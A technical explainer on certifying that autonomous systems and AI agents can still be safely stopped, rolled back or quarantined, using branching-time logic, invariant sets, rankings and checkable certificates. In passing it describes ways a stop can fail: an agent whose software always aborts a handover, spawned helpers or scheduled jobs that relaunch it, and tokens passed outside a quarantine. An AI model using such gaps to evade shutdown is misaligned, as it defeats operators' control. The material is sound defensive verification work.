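# Certifying that an autonomous system can still be rolled back, quarantined or safely stopped

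## What is being certified, and why a test is not enough

An autonomous system makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses roughly this definition, which covers delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents. People who run such systems usually want a way to limit the harm if the decisions turn out badly. A *safe stop* brings the system to an inactive state in which it can remain without causing harm. A *rollback* returns it to an earlier recorded state from which it can safely continue. A *quarantine* prevents it from affecting anything outside a stated boundary. The word *fallback* covers all three.

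Certifying a fallback means giving evidence of its *availability*, in a form that a small independent program can check. A fallback is available if it can still be carried out from every state the system may reach. Certification also has an older, legal sense, described by Fisher and colleagues, in which an independent body determines whether a system complies with regulations. A regulator might well ask for a machine-checkable certificate as part of that process, but the regulator's approval is a judgement, while the certificate is closer to a mathematical proof.

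### Fallbacks that work from some states

Anyone with a delivery robot and a tape measure could test how far it travels before braking to a stop. Streeter (2026), head of safety at Serve Robotics, writes in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that the company's robots decelerate at roughly 0.5 g, about as hard as a pedestrian or a cyclist. Starship says its robots travel at about 4 miles per hour and promises that they stop completely whenever an object is in front of them. At that speed and deceleration, the stopping distance, v²/2a, is about a third of a metre. In New Equipment Digest's *Are We Safe with Robots?*, a Starship spokesman gives 30 centimetres. These are the makers' own figures, but they are consistent with each other.

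Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent for writing and editing programs, can roll back some of its changes. It records the state of the user's code before each prompt, and a rewind command restores an earlier version. Rewinding undoes an edit the agent made directly to a file, but not a change it made by running a shell command. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also doesn't undo edits made by most subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) or edits to any file that is only a link to one stored elsewhere.

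The quarantine case is a rented server in Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Source containment*, a page of guidance on responding to security incidents, describes isolating a server by changing its security group, the set of rules that decides which traffic may pass. New connections then fail. Connections that the group already tracks stay open. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, packets on them continue to pass until the connection times out, and on most server types the default limit for an idle connection is 432,000 seconds, which is five days. A connection that keeps carrying traffic isn't idle, so it could outlast even that. (Amazon does have a blunter tool, the network access control list, which breaks existing connections.)

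An engineer who tested the rewind after an ordinary edit, or the isolation on a server with no open connections, would correctly record a pass. But that pass would be almost no evidence that the rewind works after the agent has been running shell commands, or that the isolation works when an intruder already has a connection open.

### From one state to all of them

A *state* describes the system at one moment in enough detail for the question at hand, such as a robot's position and speed or a server's open connections. A *transition* is a step from one state to the next. A *model* consists of the possible states, the transitions between them, and the states in which the system may start.

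As a toy example, a robot rolls towards a wall along a corridor of squares at 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per tick. At each tick its controller may raise the speed by one, keep it, or lower it by one, and the robot then moves the number of squares given by its new speed. Braking to a stop from speed 3 takes 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 squares, from speed 2 it takes one, and from speed 1 none. In general, a robot at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free squares to stop.

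In a test at speed 2 with five squares free, the robot brakes and stops with four squares to spare. If the controller had sped up instead, one tick later the robot would be moving at speed 3 with two squares left. The brake would work as well as it did in the test, but the robot would hit the wall even if it braked immediately, because it would no longer have enough room to stop.

Running more tests helps less than one would hope. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, by Namjoshi and Zuck, repeats Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. It also explains that exhaustive checking is hard because a system of m components with two states each can have 2^m states. Forty such components can have about 1.1 trillion states, and a test rig that checked a thousand states per second would need about 35 years to cover them all.

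The way round is to reason about states in bulk. Suppose the rules forbid the toy robot's controller any move that leaves fewer free squares than the new speed requires. The states with enough room then form an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system cannot leave under the stated rules. If the robot starts inside the set, it stays inside, so all that remains is to show that the brake works from there. Braking from speed v to v − 1 uses v − 1 squares, and

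v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2,

which is just the room that the lower speed requires. So braking never leads out of the set either. And because the speed drops by one at every tick, the robot is at rest after three ticks at most. Nobody had to run the robot, and the argument is the same for a corridor of twenty squares or twenty million.

Both halves of that argument are standard. Namjoshi and Zuck describe a deductive proof as a combination of invariants, which hold throughout, and rankings, which are quantities that keep decreasing until the program reaches its goal. Together, the two establish that a stop remains possible from every reachable state. This property can be written as a temporal formula, a statement in a logic of what may happen over time.

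### Hard to find, easy to check

Someone had to find the formula v(v − 1)/2, and finding the corresponding set for a real vehicle can be a serious research problem. But whoever receives the answer doesn't have to repeat the search.

Which two whole numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to 8,051? Most people would need a while with pencil and paper. Given the answer, 83 and 97, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, and it makes no difference who supplied the numbers or how they got them. The gap widens as the numbers grow. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (2020) reports that factoring RSA-250, a number of 250 digits, took roughly 2,700 core-years, the work of one processor core for 2,700 years. Checking the result still takes one multiplication. (RSA-250 is no longer the record. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), a preprint, mentions that others have since factored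 RSA-260 and RSA-896.)

Factoring is a slightly too convenient example, because its answer can be shown directly. Availability is a negative claim, that there is no reachable state from which the fallback fails. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives a closer example. The question is whether the points of a network can be painted in two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If they can't, a closed loop with an odd number of lines proves it, since the colours have to alternate around the loop and can't match up at the end. If they can, the colouring itself is the proof, and checking each line once rules out every odd loop in the network, however many loops there are. An invariant set provides the same kind of proof for a fallback, because checking single steps is enough to cover every possible run.

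The colouring is a *certificate*, a piece of evidence for a stated property that others can verify without trusting whoever produced it. The small program that accepts or rejects it is the *checker*. In the notation of McConnell and colleagues, a certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y together with a witness w, and the checker accepts only if w proves that y is right for x. The one essential requirement, which Namjoshi and Zuck call soundness, is that no witness of any kind can get a wrong output past the checker. (A checker that rejects everything is sound too, so soundness alone doesn't make a good one.)

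People have long checked answers this way. McConnell and colleagues trace the practice to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra has a partial check for multiplication. In 1988, Manuel Blum began a series of papers on programs that check their own work. Mehlhorn and Näher came to the idea because of a bug in the part of their software library, LEDA, that decides whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. Mehlhorn's slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, which share the survey's title, date LEDA's adoption of the principle to 1995 and the name to a 2003 conference paper.

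Operating-system research got there separately. In 1996 Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that a kernel, the core of an operating system, should accept a stranger's program if it came with a formal proof that it obeyed a published safety policy. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the method in detail the following year. Producer and recipient each compute a logical formula from the code, one whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The producer does the hard part and finds a proof. The recipient checks that proof against its own copy of the formula, so a proof of some easier statement gets the producer nowhere. Most tampering with code or proof makes the check fail, and any altered code that still passes is also safe. A digital signature gives no such assurance, since it only establishes who wrote the code, and trustworthy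 people make mistakes. (Certified Control, a later design for self-driving cars, has the main controller justify its actions to a small monitor in much the same spirit.)

Generating certificates can take much less work than a full proof of correctness. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a 1,000-line compiler transformation whose full proof took about 10,000 lines of proof script and more than a person-year. Making the same kind of transformation produce certificates took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. The guarantee is weaker, though, because each certificate covers only one run of the compiler.

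That looks like a problem for fallbacks, where the claim has to cover every run. Namjoshi and Zuck themselves list the certification of programs that never terminate, including control programs, as an open question. If the system has a suitable model, the analysis tool can produce the certificate instead of the robot's own software. The tool only has to finish one run, even if the robot runs forever. It takes the model as input and outputs that the fallback is available, with the invariant set as the witness.

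### What the proof rests on

The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for an accepted certificate to be reliable. Necula's contains only the implementation of the checking algorithm and the soundness of the safety policy. For a machine that moves in the physical world, the trusted base also includes the model of the machine's physical behavior. If a wet floor makes the toy robot lose speed more slowly than the one square per tick that the model assumes, the robot hits the wall even though the proof is still valid.

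*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) shows this dependence by writing the claim as a theorem, A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R, which means that under the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the design S satisfies the requirement R. Its example of a false assumption comes from August 2005, when the unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot of a Boeing 777 restarted in flight near Perth with two faulty accelerometers. The restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. A proof checker would have accepted a proof based on that assumption.

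### Available, triggered, acceptable

Even a sound proof about an accurate model establishes only that the fallback exists, not that something will trigger it when needed or that it will leave the world in an acceptable state.

In another of Rushby's cases, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 lost power in two engines over Europe with plenty of fuel still in its other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the one that ranked as healthier could no longer send anything. The backup systems never took over because the computers' signals indicated that at least one of the two was still working.

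Something similar may have happened on a street in Tallinn. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports a collision between a delivery robot and a bus. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, a second-hand account in an incident registry, reports that the robot entered the crossing against a red light on 26 October 2026. The bus driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell. Starship attributed the error to a misread signal, which it blamed on the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the lights. If that is right, the robot's ability to stop within 30 centimetres did not help, because its software never triggered the brakes.

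Whether a stop is safe also depends on the situation afterwards. Fox Business' *SEE IT* describes a robot that stood motionless on a railway crossing in Miami in January 2026, for roughly 15 minutes by a witness's estimate, until a passenger train hit it. Its owner, Coco Robotics, blamed a rare hardware failure and said its robots crossed those tracks several times a day. The Starship spokesman who gave the 30-centimetre figure had also said that the worst outcome of a system failure is a slow stop, but on a railway line a slow stop can lead to a collision. The Coco robot had stopped, but not safely, because it could not remain where it was without causing harm.

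A similar problem occurs in software, where a restored agent may repeat an action that has already taken effect because, as the preprint *Safe to Resume?* (2026) observes, the outside world does not roll back with it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats permission and reversibility as independent guarantees, so an agent may be permitted to take an action that nobody can undo.

The wording of the requirement therefore matters. A robot parked on railway tracks satisfies "the speed reaches zero" but not "the speed reaches zero at a place clear of roads and railways". The requirement must be written as a formula before anyone can build a certificate for it and a matching checker. Later sections cover the proof that vehicles and robots can stop safely, the monitor that determines when a simple backup controller takes over, and the shield that blocks a learned controller's dangerous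 actions. Rollback and quarantine follow, since they need proofs of their own. The last sections cover adversaries who tamper with the inputs, and how someone who had no part in producing the certificate decides whether to accept it.

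## Writing the requirement as a formula

The weakest useful statement about a stop is

AG EF stopped.

This is a formula of computation tree logic (CTL), which represents the future as a tree that branches wherever the system could do more than one thing. A *path* through the tree is one possible run of the system. The letters work in pairs, with A ("on every path") or E ("on at least one path") followed by G ("at every state along the path") or F ("at some state along the path, now or later"). So EF stopped is true of a state if some path from it leads to a stop, and AG EF stopped is true if this holds for every state the system can reach. Valmari (2015), in *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!*, calls a system "AG EF terminating" if it can always get to a state where nothing further happens.

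The AG is easy to leave out. The preprint *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists the requirement that a reply to the user should always be possible, but gives the formula as EF(Resp_H), which only means that a reply is possible from the start.

*Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) describes an aircraft landing gear controller whose state is three bits, the first of which is 0 when the gear is down and 1 when it is up. The controller starts in 000, so EF(gear down) is true initially. If the power fails in flight with the gear up, the controller restarts in 000 with the lever still in the "up" position and passes through 011 and 111. After that, no movement of the lever will lower the gear until someone switches the controller off and on again. AG EF(gear down) is therefore false, although nobody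 would notice in normal operation.

Onderka and Ratschan based the example on a real bug in a program they had written for the ATmega328P microcontroller. The program calibrates an oscillator by binary search, trying one output bit at a time and clearing any bit that makes the frequency too high. They expected that it could always return to the start of its main loop with the output at zero, which is roughly the closest such a program gets to a safe stop. Their verification tool, machine-check, found that it couldn't, using less than 20 seconds and 45 MB of memory. The program calculated the right value for the last bit but never wrote it to the output, so the output was always odd after the first calibration. They had already used the program in a physical device, which had in effect been running on seven bits instead of eight.

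One added line fixed the bug, and the recovery property then held. Checking it took 7.32 seconds and 42.75 MB, and confirming that the program never reaches an illegal instruction or one missing from the chip model took another 6.34 seconds. Checking a deliberately enlarged version with more than 2⁸⁰ reachable states took under a minute and 75 MB.

The usual technique for models of that size, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, can't handle this property because it merges states, which can create paths that the real system doesn't have. Extra paths do no harm in a proof that nothing bad ever happens, but a proof that a way out exists might rely on one of them. Machine-check also merges states, but it marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. If an unknown bit could change the answer, it splits the input responsible instead of returning a verdict. Users write the property much as it appears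 here, for instance AG![EF![pc == 9]] in one of machine-check's example files. The tool returns a verdict with some counts of states and transitions. This isn't yet a certificate, because anyone who doubts the verdict has to trust the tool or run it again.

### Why many tools can't express it

Many verification tools use a linear-time logic instead of CTL. A linear-time formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. No such formula can express "a stop is always possible".

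To see why, suppose some linear formula φ did mean that a stop is always possible. Take a system that at each step may either keep running or stop. A stop is always possible, so φ must be true of all its runs, including the one that never stops. Now take a second system that can only keep running. Its only run is that same endless one, so φ would also hold for this system, even though it has no way to stop.

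This is a practical nuisance. Hillel Wayne, a formal-methods consultant, explains in Computer Things' *Proving What's Possible* (2026) that the two specification languages he mainly uses, TLA+ and Alloy, don't support such properties directly. Plain reachability has a workaround, which is to ask the tool to prove that something never happens and see whether it finds a counterexample. "Always possible" has no such workaround. (Wayne's favourite example of why one might want it is a man who can't shut down his computer because the system preferences interrupt the shutdown.)

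Leslie Lamport proved the impossibility result in 1980. No linear formula works for all systems, but *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) describes how to write a formula for a particular system by including the system's own specification in it. Call the specification Π and the desired condition P. The formula then means that after any finite beginning of a run that obeys Π, there is some continuation that still obeys Π and makes P true at some point.

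To prove it, one looks for a helper rule that permits only some of the system's possible moves. First, any run that from some point on always follows the rule must keep returning to P, provided that it doesn't put off a permitted move forever (a *fairness* assumption). Second, it must be possible to switch to the rule after any beginning of a run.

Lamport's example has two counters, x and y, which start at 0. Each step changes x by one in either direction or, if x is 0, changes y by one in either direction. The property to prove is that y can always reach 17. The helper moves x towards 0 and then moves y towards 17. Each move lowers |x| + |y − 17| by one, so from x = 3 and y = 5, y reaches 17 in 15 moves. A helper exists whenever the property is true. Lamport constructs it by numbering each state by the fewest steps it needs to reach P and permitting only moves that lower the number.

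Lamport himself doesn't think much of what such proofs establish. In a comment on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he argues that nobody should want a possibility as a correctness property. People may claim that it should be possible to withdraw money from a cash machine, but that is possible even without an account, if a medium-sized meteorite hits the machine. What they really want is that whoever presses the right buttons gets the money. For a stop button, the corresponding formula is

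AG(pressed → AF stopped),

which means that once someone presses the button, every path leads to a stop.

He did come to see possibility proofs as useful for checking the model. In a model where nobody can ever press the button, "every press leads to a stop" is true but worthless, and checking EF pressed would reveal the mistake.

### A stop that is always possible and never happens

Lamport's objection applies even to a machine with only three states: *Running*, *Handing over* and *Stopped*. From *Running*, the machine can continue running or move to *Handing over*. From *Handing over*, its own software chooses whether to move to *Stopped* or return to *Running*. Once the machine reaches *Stopped*, it stays there.

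AG EF stopped holds, since *Stopped* can always be reached in at most two steps. But an operator who wants a stop may wait forever, because the software can end every handover by returning to *Running*. A button that triggers the handover wouldn't help, as the software would still control how it ends. This machine would also pass Lamport's method, with a helper that goes from *Running* to *Handing over* to *Stopped*, because the helper makes the software's choices as well as the operator's.

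One could try to make the machine meet the requirement by adding a stronger fairness assumption, that software which repeatedly has the chance to stop will eventually do so. Sometimes this is reasonable. Valmari studies an algorithm in which processes wait for a turn by repeating a test, and AF fails only because a process might repeat the test forever. He considers EF much better than nothing in such cases, partly because it needs no fairness assumption. For a fallback, though, the assumption would be about software that the operator no longer trusts.

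The microcontroller result has the same limitation. It shows that some sequence of inputs returns the program to the start of its loop, but not that the inputs the program actually receives will do so.

*On the Complexity of Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems* (Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues, 2021) defines recoverability for systems with time limits. In its example, drones must keep recent photographs of certain sites and never run out of charge, while the wind pushes them about. A *point of no return* is a state that is still acceptable but from which every continuation eventually reaches an unacceptable one, such as an empty battery or an out-of-date photograph. A system is recoverable if it can do its job at all and no run that has been acceptable so far can reach a point of no return. The paper proves that, for systems that can take only finitely many actions in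 a limited time, this is the same as having an acceptable way to continue from every state on such a run.

Points of no return are a useful idea, but the definition allows for favourable wind. Each move in the model uses one unit of a drone's charge, and being blown along uses none. A drone five squares from its base with four units left can't fly home on its own, but if the wind might carry it over two of those squares, it is not at a point of no return (leaving the photographs aside). Kanovich and colleagues also define *survivability*, which requires every run to be acceptable, but they concede that this may be too costly or unattainable. An operator wants a requirement between these two, in which the controller chooses the drone's moves but not the wind.

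### Making the stop compulsory

The formula therefore has to specify who chooses which moves. Let B be the *backup controller*, the simple, verified controller that carries out the fallback. In a notation that logicians use for games, ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ means "B can choose its own moves so that, whatever everything else does, the following holds". The formula

AG ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ F stopped

then means that B can force a stop from every reachable state. For the three-state machine this is false if B can only ask for a handover. It becomes true if B is a relay that cuts the motor's power and takes the machine straight to *Stopped* from either of the other states.

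"Everything else" includes the wind, the floor, other traffic and the main controller. The model has to include limits on how these behave, since no controller can stop a robot on a floor without friction. If two states give the same sensor readings, B has to make the same move in both. Once engineers have fixed B's program, B has no choices left, so they can check the simpler formula AF stopped on the system with B in charge.

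The disturbances in a model must also include a component going silent. Valmari's model of the waiting processes contained an indexing mistake, but a check that a process could always get its turn found nothing wrong, because whenever one process was stuck, another eventually came along and released it. After he let processes retire for good, the checker quickly found that the remaining one could wait forever. A stop that depends on another component's next message has the same weakness, and a check will miss it if that component never goes silent in the model.

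F sets no time limit. "The quarantine eventually takes hold" is true even of the isolated Amazon server whose idle connections take five days to close. The requirement needs a deadline k:

AG ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ F≤k stopped.

Deadlines are easy to get slightly wrong in a formula. *A model of actors and grey failures* (2022) defines n-recoverability, roughly the ability to behave as expected again after time n, and replaces an earlier definition that was too strict. Because several actions can happen at the same instant, the new definition requires only that each path of actions at time n contain some suitable state. A *Technical Report* (2024) on time-bounded resilience, a related property with a deadline, includes an automated check written in Maude, a language for rule-based models.

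A regulator also cannot choose k freely. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a preprint on the governance of AI agents, the physics of braking determines how long a train needs to stop, and no rule can shorten that time, but a rule can limit the train's speed. In the formula, a speed limit reduces the set of states that AG has to cover. If the toy robot from the previous section is limited to speed 2, it stops within two ticks instead of three.

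A robot that crashes into a wall has also stopped, possibly well within the deadline. The last addition is therefore U, "until", which requires one condition to hold at every state until another becomes true:

AG ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ (safe U≤k stopped).

Control engineers call this a *reach-avoid* requirement, because the system must reach one set of states while avoiding another. A backup controller's *recoverable set* is the set of states from which it meets this requirement. The whole formula therefore means that the system never leaves the recoverable set while the main controller is in charge.

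The preprint *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) assumes that from every state that isn't already unsafe, a HALT action leads to a safe state that the system never leaves. This assumption is stronger than the formula above, and the certificates depend on it. It may well be false for an agent that is halfway through moving a company's customer records from one database to another.

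### What the words have to mean

The formula's usefulness depends on how well "safe" and "stopped" are defined. Most of the effort goes into defining them for software, where a single agent can run in several places at once. In the table, "restored" is the condition a rollback must reach.

| | Vehicle or robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Its speed is zero, its brakes hold without power, and it stands clear of roads and railways. | No copy is running, nothing will start one, and no request it has sent can still take effect. |
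| Restored | Its software and settings match a recorded version that suits where the machine is now and what it is doing. | Its files and memory match a recorded state, and it has an accurate list of what it has done to the outside world since then. |
| Quarantined | No command gets in or out by radio, and the machine can't leave a marked area. | No copy exists outside the boundary, no connection crosses it, and no credential the agent has held still works outside. |

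The landing-gear controller shows why a restored vehicle's state has to match its surroundings. The restart returned the controller to a valid earlier state, 000, but that state was for an aircraft with its gear down.

Copies matter because ending one process doesn't show that the others have stopped. An agent may have started helpers or scheduled a job that will launch it again later. Credentials matter because an access token works for whoever holds it, so cutting an agent's network connection doesn't disable a token it has already passed on. A payment order that the agent sent just before the stop will also go through unless someone cancels it. If nobody can cancel such requests, the operator has to wait for them, and the deadline k can't be shorter than the longest time a request may spend in a queue.

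*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes stopping an agent from reversing its effects. Its principle of interruptibility requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for halting it and, where necessary, reverting its effects. A formula that requires only that the agent be "stopped" can be satisfied while all of the agent's mistakes remain in place.

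The formula can include these conditions only if the model records them. The natural state of an agent built on a language model is the entire transcript of its work, which has no fixed length limit. The preprint on tool-using agents therefore replaces the transcript with a finite list of facts. This works as long as the facts and the description of each action cover everything relevant to safety, such as which path a "delete" command applies to. If the list doesn't record which tokens are still valid, a checker will accept a proof of quarantine for an agent whose tokens still work.

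### Fallbacks that disable one another

Suppose that an operator can do two things to a running agent. Cutting the network puts it in quarantine. Downloading a recovery image, a stored copy of an earlier state, from a server outside the boundary restores it. Both work from the running state, so EF quarantined and EF restored are both true. But once the network is down nobody can download the image, and

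EF(quarantined ∧ EF restored)

is false, where ∧ means "and".

In this model, AG would have revealed the problem: AG EF restored is false because the quarantined state is reachable and no path leads from it to a restored one. But different people may prove the two fallbacks on different models. Someone certifying the rollback could easily use a model in which nobody ever cuts the network, while the person certifying the quarantine has no reason to include recovery images. Each proof would be correct for its own model, and the operator would discover the conflict during an incident.

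Letting the operator lift the quarantine makes the combined formula true, but in a way that defeats the purpose, since it reconnects a suspect agent in order to repair it. A better requirement is

AG(quarantined → E[quarantined U (quarantined ∧ restored)]),

which means that from every quarantined state, some path leads to restoration with the quarantine in force throughout. Keeping a copy of the image inside the boundary would satisfy it. As before, replacing E with ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ turns the possibility into something that the backup controller can force.

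Other pairs conflict too. Restoring a whole server to last week's snapshot also restores last week's firewall rules, which may undo a quarantine imposed this morning. A vehicle that cuts its power to stop can't receive an earlier version of its software. If a robot receives its stop command by radio, a quarantine that blocks the radio also blocks the command, so the robot needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on the radio.

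## Building a certificate and checking it

The formula AG ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ (safe U≤k stopped) is about every possible run of the system, but a certificate for it only has to deal with single steps. It consists of a set I of states, a fallback action for each state in I, and a *rank* for each state in I, a whole number that counts how many steps the backup controller may still need. With these and a copy of the model, the checker confirms that

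1. every state in which the system may start is in I;
2. every action that the main controller is permitted to take in I leads to a state in I;
3. the fallback action also leads to a state in I, and lowers the rank unless it is already zero, in which case it stays zero;
4. every state in I is safe, and every state of rank zero is a safe stop.

"Leads to" means that the result follows whatever the wind, the floor and other traffic do within the limits of the model. If all the conditions on the list hold, the system stays in I while the main controller is in charge. Once the backup controller takes over, the rank falls at every step until the system stops safely. The largest rank in I is the deadline k.

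Because the certificate includes the fallback actions, the checker only has to confirm that they work, not search for them. Availability is a claim of the form "for every state there is an action such that...", and *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes the usual certificate for such claims, a *Skolem function*, which supplies a suitable choice for each case.

The rank excludes machines like the three-state one in the previous section, where the backup controller could only request a handover and the software could always go back to *Running*. Its three states form an invariant set, and requesting a handover never leads out of it. But no ranks can be assigned to these states, because *Handing over* would have to rank both below *Running*, since the request leads there, and above it, since the software may return.

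### The robot on the grid

For the toy robot, (d, v) denotes a state with d free squares ahead and speed v. The certificate consists of the set I of states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, braking as the fallback action, and v as the rank. Braking from (3, 3) takes the robot through (1, 2) and (0, 1) to (0, 0), where it stops directly in front of the wall without touching it.

In (3, 3) the main controller is not allowed to hold its speed, because that leads to (0, 3), which is full speed with no room left. In (6, 3) it is allowed to, because that leads to (3, 3), which is still in I. A corridor with up to 20 free squares has 84 states, of which 80 are in I. The robot has at most three actions in each, so the checker has to try at most 240 single steps.

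Suppose someone submits the set d ≥ v instead. The robot can stop safely from every state in this set, so the certificate's claim is true. The checker still rejects the certificate, because braking from (3, 3) leads to (1, 2), which isn't in the set. The robot can stop safely from (1, 2) too, but the checker can't establish this because it only checks one step ahead. Much of the work of building a certificate is finding a safe set that is also closed in this sense.

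Disturbances change the set. If the floor may have one wet patch, where braking has no effect for one tick, a robot that brakes in (3, 3) could end up in (0, 3). The state must therefore record whether the patch may still lie ahead. While the patch may still lie ahead, a robot at speed v needs v extra squares, or v(v + 1)/2 in total, and one extra tick. At speed 3, it needs six squares instead of three, and its deadline is four ticks instead of three.

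### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Real distances and speeds vary smoothly, so there are no single steps to check. Control engineers replace the set I with a *barrier function* h, which is zero or positive exactly for the states in I. For every permitted action and every disturbance in the model, it must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

throughout I, where α is a positive constant. The inequality lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after time t, so it never becomes negative.

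A *Lyapunov function* V takes the place of the rank. It is positive until the system has stopped and zero afterwards, and while the backup controller is in charge and V is positive, it must satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −c

for some positive constant c. The system then stops within V/c seconds. Textbooks often ask only for dV/dt < 0, which is too weak for a deadline. A robot whose speed halves every second satisfies that condition with V = v, and never quite stops.

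Suppose a robot is x metres from a wall and moving towards it at speed v, with brakes that decelerate it at a. A suitable barrier function is h = x − v²/2a, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. During braking, x and v²/2a both fall at rate v, so h stays constant and the inequality holds. With V = v, dV/dt = −a, so the robot stops within v/a seconds.

If the main controller holds its speed, h falls at rate v, which the inequality permits only while v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, a robot that travels at 4 miles per hour and brakes at 0.5 g must start slowing about 2.1 metres from the wall. With α = 10 per second, it can wait until it is about half a metre away. Both settings are safe in the model, but the second leaves little margin for anything the model omits.

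Nobody can write down such a formula for a legged robot on rubble. One alternative is to derive the barrier from the backup controller's predicted path, which gives the *backup control barrier functions* described in a later section. Another is to train a neural network to serve as h or V.

Training adjusts the network until the inequality holds at many sample states. The result is a candidate, because the inequality may fail between the samples. A verifier therefore searches the whole region for a state where the inequality fails. If it finds one, training continues with that state added to the samples. If it proves that there is none, the network and the proof together form the certificate.

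Proving this is harder than it sounds, even for a network small enough to write out. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Two of them are enough for the toy robot:

n(v) = max(0, v − 1) + max(0, v − 2)

gives 0, 0, 1 and 3 for the speeds 0 to 3, the same as v(v − 1)/2. Braking stays in the set if n(v) − n(v − 1) − (v − 1) is never negative. The simplest kind of verifier replaces each quantity with an interval. If v can be any number from 2 to 3, n(v) is between 1 and 3, n(v − 1) between 0 and 1, and v − 1 between 1 and 2. The whole expression is therefore between −2 and 2, which settles nothing.

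The expression is actually always zero. The interval method misses this because it treats the three terms as independent, although they all depend on the same v. Splitting the range in half narrows the result to between −1 and 1, and further splitting shrinks the negative part but never removes it. Better verifiers keep the terms as expressions in v, here 2v − 3, v − 2 and v − 1, which cancel. That still leaves no margin, so a tiny rounding error could make the result negative.

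### Proofs in branching-time logic

When the model is finite, a tool can produce the certificate automatically. Namjoshi and Zuck describe model checkers that emit a proof with their verdict, including for branching-time formulas. The check becomes a game in which one player makes the "there is a path" choices and an opponent makes the "on every path" choices. The certificate is the winner's strategy, written as invariants and rankings. The first player wins if the formula is true, and the opponent wins if it is false. The certificate guards against bugs in the model checker, which typically runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

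A proof can also follow the formula step by step. Schuppe and Gurov (2023), in *Soundness and Completeness of a Model-Checking Proof System for CTL*, give a one-page set of rules for this. To prove AG φ in a state, one proves φ there and AG φ in every successor. To prove EF φ, one proves either φ in the state itself or EF φ in one successor. Each proof keeps a list of the states it has already visited. In an AG proof, returning to a listed state finishes that branch, since the proof has already dealt with that state. An EF proof may not return to a listed state, because a cycle brings it no closer to a state where φ holds.

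The proof of AG EF stopped for the three-state machine starts in *Running*, where EF stopped holds because the machine can reach *Stopped* through *Handing over*. The successors of *Running* are *Running* itself, which is already on the list, and *Handing over*, from which the machine can reach *Stopped* in one step. The only new state after that is *Stopped*, where EF stopped holds immediately. Its only successor is itself, so the proof is complete. An attempt to prove AF stopped fails immediately, because the rule for AF needs a proof for every successor, and *Running* is one of its own successors.

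On a finite model, the search for a proof always ends, because each step either shortens the formula or adds a new state to the list. Every true formula also has a proof. Schuppe and Gurov designed the system for a logic course in Stockholm and for models of up to a few thousand states, and left "until" as an exercise.

The reach-avoid requirement needs "until", which is part of the logic in *SCTL*, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2016). Their prover, SCTLProV, outputs a proof of either the formula or its negation, and an independent program can check both kinds of proof. They report that its speed compares well with established model checkers such as NuSMV. Their logic can also relate two states. In one example, a vehicle on another planet must, from any position, eventually get more than a given distance away from that position. Rollback has the same form, because "restored" compares the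 present state with an earlier one.

These proofs list each visited state, so they get longer as the model grows, whereas the inequality d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 stays the same length however long the corridor is.

### The cost of finding and the cost of checking

A tool can find a certificate for a finite model by working backwards from the safe stops. It gives these rank 0, then gives rank 1 to every other safe state with an action that is sure to lead to rank 0, then rank 2 to each remaining safe state with an action sure to lead to rank 0 or 1, and so on until no more states qualify. In game terms, the ranked states form a *winning region*, which matters again for shields. Each pass is simple, but the number of states can be enormous, which is also a problem for a checker that goes through a table of states. The certificate's main advantage here is that the checker can be much simpler than the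 tool, rather than much faster.

The gap is far wider for *Petri nets*, a standard model of parallel processes. A Petri net has *places* that hold tokens, and each action removes some tokens and adds others. The places might stand for an agent's running helpers, its pending jobs and its free slots. Because a place can hold any number of tokens, the net can have infinitely many states.

Jančar and Leroux study whether such a system is always resettable in *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and Its Ackermannian Complexity* (2024). They call a set H a *home-space* for the starting states if every reachable state can reach H, which is AG EF again. An algorithm for a special case dates from 1989. Jančar and Leroux show that the question is also decidable when the starting states and H are any *semilinear* sets, roughly those definable by formulas that use addition but not multiplication.

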